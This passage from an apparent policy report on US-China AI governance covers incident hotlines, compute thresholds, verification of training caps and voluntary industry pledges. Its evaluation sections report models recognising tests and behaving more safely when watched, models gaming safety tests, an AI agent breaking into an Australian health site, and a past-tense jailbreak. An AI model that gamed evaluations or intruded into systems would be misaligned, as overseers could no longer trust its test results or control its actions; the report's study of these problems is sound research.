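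| By when? | Promptly, with no time limit | Before a major operation starts |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty | No penalty |

Supporters of the channel often compare it to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, told the Chinese broadcaster that the company had discussed a "red phone" of this kind. The original hotline was a telegraph link for encrypted messages, and the two governments built it quickly. They signed a memorandum to create it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the link opened that August. An annex specified the cable route and the equipment.

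A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and regular test messages would be an easy way to start one.

The American government also cannot pass on a warning that it has not received. According to China Central Television, OpenAI noticed its agent's June intrusion into the Australian health site only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the site had been Chinese, the warning would have arrived nearly three months late even through a perfect channel. For warnings to arrive sooner, Washington and Beijing would have to require their own developers to look for such incidents and report them quickly.

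### Evidence of restraint

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

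The essay bears directly on the payoffs. If a government believed the essay, it would have little reason to want to win alone, because the winner would also be in danger. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the essay is less likely than a UN speech to be a bluff for foreigners. But China is behind in the race, so it benefits from persuading everyone that racing is dangerous, and the essay doesn't commit the government to anything.

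Both presidents have endorsed human control of AI, but that phrase is as general as any of the principles governments have signed since 2019. The American order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 is stronger evidence that the United States would accept limits, because the government asked China for nothing in return. It will evidently restrain its own companies when it sees an immediate danger, though it chose a short restriction that it could lift at any time.

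Bessent's plans for the dialogue also give some reason for hope. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). Sharing test methods would let each side see how seriously the other takes the risks. But the plan does not include a commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

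### Evidence of racing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. AsiaOne reported that the new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent described it as second-tier and said Chinese companies had ordered few. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the latest restrictions to test the two leaders' goodwill.

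Export controls limit China but not the United States, and they make an agreement limiting both countries harder to reach. Relief from the controls is probably what Beijing wants most from Washington on AI, but the Americans kept the subject out of the September talks.

The controls could have the opposite effect on Washington, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down a little without losing it. This is why Amodei supports both the controls and a slower pace. A government with this aim would tighten the controls and use the time gained for safety work. But in the interview where he announced the agreement on military AI, Bessent said that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

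The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" with American models. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported that during talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique.

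Americans who see distillation as theft will trust Chinese promises less. But distillation also weakens one argument for racing. An unnamed American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If so, Chinese companies depend on American progress, and an American slowdown would slow them too. The United States would then lose less by accepting limits alone than Bessent fears. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors. If they are right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies less.

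Both countries are also building separate blocs. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an agreement with Japan, South Korea and other partners to secure the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. China has its new organisation in Shanghai. Supply pacts make sense for any country that depends on imports, so they don't prove hostility, but a government that expected a long truce would need them less. A clearer sign of rivalry came early in 2026, when the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy for an "AI-first" military and said that the United States would win the race, as China Central Television reported.

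The evidence on the United States mostly suggests that slowing frontier development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would prefer to keep going even if China slowed down. China's public statements better fit an assurance game, in which it would slow down if it were confident that the United States would too, but China has given up little by making them so far. Neither government has tested the other by offering, for example, to stop training above some threshold if inspectors could confirm that its rival had stopped too.

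### How much rivalry explains

If the race were the whole explanation, the two countries would have agreed quickly on measures that don't affect it. The Lima sentence fits that prediction, but the incident channel fits it less well. Deciding who answers the telephone would not put either country behind, yet more than two months after the Washington summit neither had announced a decision.

Secrecy may explain part of the delay. A country that reports a break-in by one of its AI agents admits a failure and may reveal a method of attack that the other side could copy. The sender takes most of the risk for a warning that mainly benefits the receiver, so even a warning system can be a small prisoner's dilemma. Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing to share only what the victim needs to protect itself.

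Rivalry with China also does not explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. China signed it, and it would not have slowed any American company. The US government objects to international rules in general, and Trump repeated that objection at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Some of that opposition would probably remain even if China stopped building frontier models.

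Rivalry better explains why the G7's code is voluntary. China is not in the G7, but members might still have worried that binding their own developers would give China an advantage.

### An agreement without one of them

An agreement that left out the United States or China could still matter, depending on what it required. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent. France and China refused to sign it and kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had carried out most of the tests, stopped, as did Britain.

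How much an incident-reporting agreement covers depends heavily on which country is missing. The best-documented break-ins of summer 2026 all involved agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. An agreement already in place between governments would have covered all of them if only China had stayed out, but none if the United States had. Chinese companies may have had incidents that nobody reported, so the real difference could be smaller.

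Rules on sales depend more on where customers are than on where developers are, so large markets such as the EU and India could require safety tests even if the United States and China did not take part. These rules would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use or one that an army built.

A limit on frontier training depends much more on both countries taking part. If only the United States and its allies stopped, they would delay progress until China caught up, which by most public comparisons would take months. If only China stopped, the most capable models would keep improving at the same speed, because American companies build them.

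## Can a safety commitment be defined and checked?

A government willing to accept limits on AI if its rival did too would still need a rule that both sides interpret the same way and a way to check whether the other side follows it. If nobody can provide these, the talks may have stopped at principles for technical reasons, and better politics would not help much. Researchers have made progress on rules about large data centres, but they know far less about how to define or check what a model will do once people are using it.

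### Counting operations

Most AI laws that set a threshold use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. A developer can calculate this number before training a model, when nobody yet knows how dangerous the model will be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what worries policymakers and what they can measure.

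*Example: how big is 10^26 operations?*

A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, or about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes roughly 2.9 million chip-days, or 96 days on 30,000 chips.

The computing needed for a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, and a developer could finish the run in the same 96 days with 3,750 chips. After about 27 months the run would also fall below the EU's lower threshold. Across the whole plausible range, the run would be below a fixed threshold of 10^26 after two years,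 needing about 3 × 10^25 operations if the halving took 14 months and less than 4 × 10^24 if it took 5.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for such gains. Governments could write this measure into a rule, but they would have to agree on the rate of progress. The range above implies an adjustment of between threefold and 28-fold over two years.

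A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models, because developers spend more on training every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. A regulator with a small staff would want to raise the threshold to keep the list manageable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold tenfold and review it regularly. Officials worried about a particular ability would want to lower the threshold instead.

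Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. Developers increasingly get better results by letting a model use more computing while it works on an answer, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Officials also have to rely on the developer for the training figure. Ansari found no independent technical check on it in the EU, the United States or Britain.

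These faults do little harm if the threshold only decides which models officials examine more closely, the use *Beyond Training* favours, but they are serious if the threshold is the rule itself, as in a cap on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for checking international agreements. Four of them set a cap, and the caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

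### Testing the model itself

A threshold based on test results addresses the danger directly. For example, a rule might apply once a model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a pathogen, however little computing power went into the model. But someone has to write a test that accurately measures this ability, and two governments have to get the same result from it.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testers can't yet reliably check whether a model is safe. Many tests use multiple-choice questions, which models can answer through shortcuts. Good scores also fail to predict how models behave in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their test scores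 stayed about the same. Testers also can't anticipate every way around a safeguard, and people have got past safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Many developers also use red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The results depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they get and which tools the model can use. A team that finds no problems may just have had too little time or access.

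According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The scientists behind the Beijing red lines wanted developers to provide that assurance. A treaty could still use tests, because they are better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a realistic network during a test has shown that it can do so, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't.

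The report also gives governments some shared evidence for negotiations, though its list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Later work has confirmed the problem and shown that it is more complicated.

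*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised its score if the explanation was right and lowered it if the explanation was wrong. A poor score may therefore mean that the model misunderstood the exercise, and a good score may mean that it guessed what the testers wanted.

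A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found a large effect in the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that when a line was added telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's because the added line hinted at what the test measured.

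Anthropic's own audits offer similar evidence. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

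The Singapore laboratory Neo Research tested Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios that threatened the models' goals or continued operation. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), the models' awareness of being tested rose within months from almost nothing to near American levels.

OpenAI researchers have proposed a partial remedy in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. They take real conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details, and see how the new model continues them. Developers can do this themselves, but a foreign inspector would need access to millions of users' conversations, which few governments would allow even with identifying details removed.

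### The institutes' joint tests

A network of national AI institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit works mainly on better tests. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The members launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they confirmed a new mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

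The members have run three joint tests:

- **November 2024.** In this pilot, they ran one model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published lessons about the process, such as how to make the two sets of tools work together.
- **February 2025.** Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of whether models follow safety rules in different languages, as described in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and AI graders did not always agree with human ones.
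- **July 2025.** The third test covered AI agents, with tasks on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

The institutes designed these exercises to improve their methods and did not use them to decide whether any model was safe enough to release. Their later agreement is also about method. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points, including that evaluators should settle their objective first, report enough for others to repeat the test, and include estimates of uncertainty. The members had not agreed on how much information to share or how to test a whole system, with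 its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone.

In July 2026 they completed their first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance's subjects, which include choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping logs, but not a pass mark. The guidance is a modest result after 20 months, but a treaty with a test threshold would need it, because two governments that test the same model with different settings can get different scores.

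The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Negotiators could use the same advice. The ministers in Seoul skipped this step when they promised thresholds.

### Waiting for the behaviour

A rule can also take effect when a model takes a certain action, such as breaking into a computer system or switching off its own monitoring. The American incident-reporting laws work this way. Such a rule does not require anyone to predict which models will be dangerous, and it does not go out of date as training gets cheaper.

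The disadvantage of using behaviour as a trigger is that the harm may happen first. Somebody also has to notice it, which took OpenAI about two months in the Australian case. Behaviour therefore works well as a trigger for a warning, but not for a ban on anything irreversible.

A ban on dangerous behaviour also needs a measurement that both sides accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can detect whether a model will cause harm.

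### Finding the chips

Because behaviour is hard to measure, most work on verification concentrates on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declarations are true and that they are complete.

The second task starts with chip accounting. Inspectors would record each new AI chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and testing, and confirm that it arrived at a registered data centre. They would need to watch very few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this enough to track new chips today. As a last resort, governments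 could stop production.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If these were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three days. They are probably scattered among many owners, but nobody can verify this.

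Satellites can find the largest sites without anyone's permission. Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable. In one study, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of three sizes of site with the chip speed used above.

| H100 chips at the site | Power | What an outsider could see | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
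|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant too big for the building | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 79 years | 289 days |

A high cap is therefore much easier to check than a low one. To break a cap of 10^26 operations within a year, a developer needs a site that satellites can usually find. Someone could break the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose with a container of chips, given enough time, which is why they also propose monitoring any group of more than about 16 H100s. Efficiency gains slowly reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so smaller sites that are harder to find can reach it. If that requirement keeps halving every eight months, in two years a site with 1,000 chips could take about a year to reach an ability that requires 10^26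 operations today.

Electricity records help identify large data centres because they draw power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a 100-kilowatt site would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

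### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors inside a known data centre can count the machines, check serial numbers and confirm that some stay switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. But inspectors cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

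Training records would help with this. The developer would keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, rerun each from its starting copy on a machine they trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Rerunning 1% of a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chip-days, or $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, compared with about $139 million for the full run. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code or data designed to fool this check is still an open problem.

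Records cover only the runs that a developer declares. Inspectors would look for undeclared runs by adding up the declared work and comparing the total with what the chips could have done.

*Example: missing operations*

A data centre with 30,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 96 days. If its owner declares 7 × 10^25 for serving customers and 2 × 10^25 for training, 10^25 operations remain unexplained. That capacity may have gone unused, or somebody may have used it to train a secret model. Even if inspectors could measure the total to within 1%, they could be off by up to 10^24 operations, which is as much as the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

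Sensors could narrow the gap. According to Ansari, software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried the method on an operator who disguises the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines that case using recordings of the current that an Nvidia H200 draws, including during training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would capture all traffic on the line between a data centre and the internet for later checking.

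The most thorough method would build the meter into the chip. In one proposal that Ansari describes, 10,000 tiny security blocks, taking up less than 1% of an H100, would each count down a permitted number of operations and then need a new licence. Current chips have debugging counters that could do part of the job, but an owner could tamper with them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If manufacturers had started in 2026, a treaty could have relied on such meters starting between 2031 and 2034.

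### Asking the people involved

A secret training run needs engineers, managers and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it. Governments could give staff a confidential way to report violations to an international body. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues think both methods are relatively simple, have good precedents and could provide some assurance with little preparation.

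Nobody knows how well these methods would work. That depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Employees in a country that jails informers would have good reason to stay silent. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could talk.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into networks without the other side's consent. The United States and China presumably already watch each other's AI projects. But other countries have trouble checking such evidence, and a government that publishes it may expose its source. Intelligence is therefore more useful for directing inspections than for proving a violation to other countries.

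### How soon it could work

Researchers disagree about how ready verification methods are because they make different assumptions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade methods based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari finds that the hardware methods most useful for a treaty are the least mature, and warns that chip manufacturing may soon become less concentrated.

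Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites, partly because inspectors can cut the power if they cannot tell what the chips are doing. That is technically correct, but few governments would join a treaty that might shut down their data centres whenever a sensor gave a doubtful reading. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse such political obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They do expect costs to rise as thresholds fall, because more organisations would have enough chips to break the rules.

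### Inspection and secrets

The closer inspectors get to the evidence, the more they could steal. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and anyone who copies its weights has the whole product. Training code and data are nearly as valuable, and the armed forces may use the same data centre. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a country proving that it is following the rules while its most important secrets, and its rival's, stay secure.

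Testers also need to keep some information from developers. If a developer sees the questions in a biological weapons test, it can train the model to fail them. Some of the questions may themselves be dangerous. Canada's AI safety institute therefore recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive test material.

Baker and colleagues suggest using small computer clusters guarded by both sides. The developer would load the model, the inspectors would load the test, and the cluster would release only the result. This would protect both sides' secrets, provided everyone trusted the cluster. Chinese officials would have good reason to consider that an American chip might contain a backdoor for American intelligence. Baker and colleagues want open designs that each side can compare with the finished chip, but this too needs more research.

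Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which is that any tampering with the equipment should leave a trace. The equipment does not have to be impossible to break into. A broken seal gives other countries a reason to demand an explanation, even though it does not prove that a country has cheated.

Making inspection too powerful is also dangerous. A chip with a remote off switch would let whoever controlled the switch shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such shutdown.

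### Which measures governments could check

| Measure | Could another government check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or audit summary | Now | The framework may be lax |
| Warn a country that an AI agent has broken into its systems | Now, if the victim also discovers the break-in | Nobody may notice |
| Declare every data centre above 10 MW | Now, mostly | A determined government might hide one |
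| Keep a particular data centre switched off | Now, with inspectors on site | The owner must let them in |
| Keep training in declared data centres below a high cap | After development | Disguised work and errors in measurement |
| Release only the exact model that passed a test | After development | Both sides must trust the testing machine |
| Keep training everywhere below a low cap | No known method | Small hidden sites |
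| Never use a published model to design a weapon | No known method | A few machines are enough |
| Release only models that will behave safely | No known method | Tests cannot rule out harm, and models may recognise them |

### Whether verification is an excuse

Governments have signed many agreements without a way to check compliance, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. A government that says it is refusing an AI agreement because it can't verify compliance may simply not want the agreement.

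This suspicion is reasonable for the measures that governments could check now. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours needs no new technology, as the American state laws show. A lack of monitoring technology therefore does not explain why the summits, the G7 and the UN have not made either one a duty.

The suspicion is weaker for a cap on training. Even a government that sincerely wanted the cap would need verification because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it could be at a strategic disadvantage if a rival secretly exceeded the cap.

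Governments that are waiting for better verification can pay to develop it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. They could also let foreign experts test inspection methods at a data centre that holds no sensitive models. This would need no treaty and reveal very little.

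## Do voluntary commitments change what companies do?

Companies have already promised to do several things that governments could check today, such as publishing a safety framework. If they keep these promises, the lack of a treaty matters less. Most leading American developers have published what they promised. But the promises let companies decide how much risk is too much, and outsiders can't tell whether companies have kept some of the most important promises.

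### The four main pledges

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight promises:

- have their own staff and outsiders try to make models misbehave
- share information about risks with governments and each other
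- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated content
- publish what models can and cannot do
- study AI's risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is fairly specific about model weights. Under it, companies should give access only to people who need it for their jobs, and should run a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights. But the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

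Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

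On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The White House calls its contents a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not among the six. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have:

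- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published a short timetable, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls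 and will "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee.

The Dumfries House Principles came out on 4 December 2026. They began at a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, led the later talks. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists ten principles, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable".

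It is uncertain whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies only as contributors to the text, and adds that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

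| Blank | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | 16 companies | 20 companies | Six companies | Developers in general |
| What triggers the duty? | A new model more powerful than those already available | Risks above thresholds that each company sets | Training or deploying a frontier model, with no definition | Nothing specific |
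| What must they do? | Keep eight promises on testing, security and disclosure | Publish a framework, and stop if they cannot reduce the risks enough | Set up controls, an internal team, an audit and a board committee | Make AI "safe, honest, and transparent by design" |
| By when? | Immediately | February 2025 for the frameworks | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | Nobody named | The internal team, the auditor and the board committee | Nobody |
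| What follows a breach? | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty announced | No penalty |

The pledges have become more specific about procedure but not about risk. The 2026 accord is the first of the four to include both dates and someone to check compliance. But only the Seoul companies promised to stop if a model was too dangerous, and the accord sets no level of risk at which its signatories must stop. As Stan points out, it also doesn't set a date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December whose report takes two years.

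The accord improves on the earlier pledges in one respect. It says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, and that their controls should operate during training. The 2023 commitments focused on making products safe before release, which left a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched what it had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its promises, and ignored leaks and press reports.

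The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about 8 of the 15 points available to them on the three questions about this subject.

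A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some signatories barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. A high score does not show that the pledge made any difference, because a company may have been testing its models anyway. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

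The study is more informative about the pledge's design. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they had kept the other seven promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment. They also recommend that pledges specify what evidence would count as success and suit each company's kind of business.

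### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check because a framework is a public document with a due date. In September 2024, four months after the summit, Alaga and colleagues' *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with one. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 signatories still had not. The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai).

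The number of frameworks tripled in 14 months, and several companies published one for the first time. This is the best evidence that a pledge can change what companies do, although the Seoul promise may not be the only cause. By 2025 companies could also see that the EU and California were preparing to require such documents. Pledges are weakest as a replacement for a treaty, because if American companies publish frameworks and Chinese companies don't, neither government can use them to judge whether the other country's developers are holding back.

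### What the frameworks promise

Most frameworks consist of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", in which a company says how it will respond if tests show that a model has reached a certain ability. The response can be mild. Under Microsoft's framework, for example, a model with low or medium risk can go ahead, while one with high or critical risk needs further review and safeguards.

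*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would score 54%, so unachievable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

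The gaps are largest where an outsider would most need a clear answer:

- **How much risk is too much.** Every company scored below 25% on this. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them.
- **Who decides.** Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often do not identify who has the final decision.
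- **Who checks.** Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.
- **Unknown dangers.** Most scored near zero on promising to look for risks that nobody has listed yet.

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and based their criteria on a framework that one of them had helped write. Readers who think nuclear power is the wrong model for software will give the totals less weight. The team scored only the documents, so a company with careful engineers but a vague document would score badly. Vagueness still matters, though, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "consider" something.

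The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a range of behaviour, including safety research and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers relied on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so the grades depend heavily on what companies chose to disclose.

### Missed and weakened promises

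Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a safety report, and published one about three weeks later. It said it had waited because the release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. The two sides disagreed about whether a model that the public could already use had been "released". The commitments could have prevented this disagreement by defining when a report was due.

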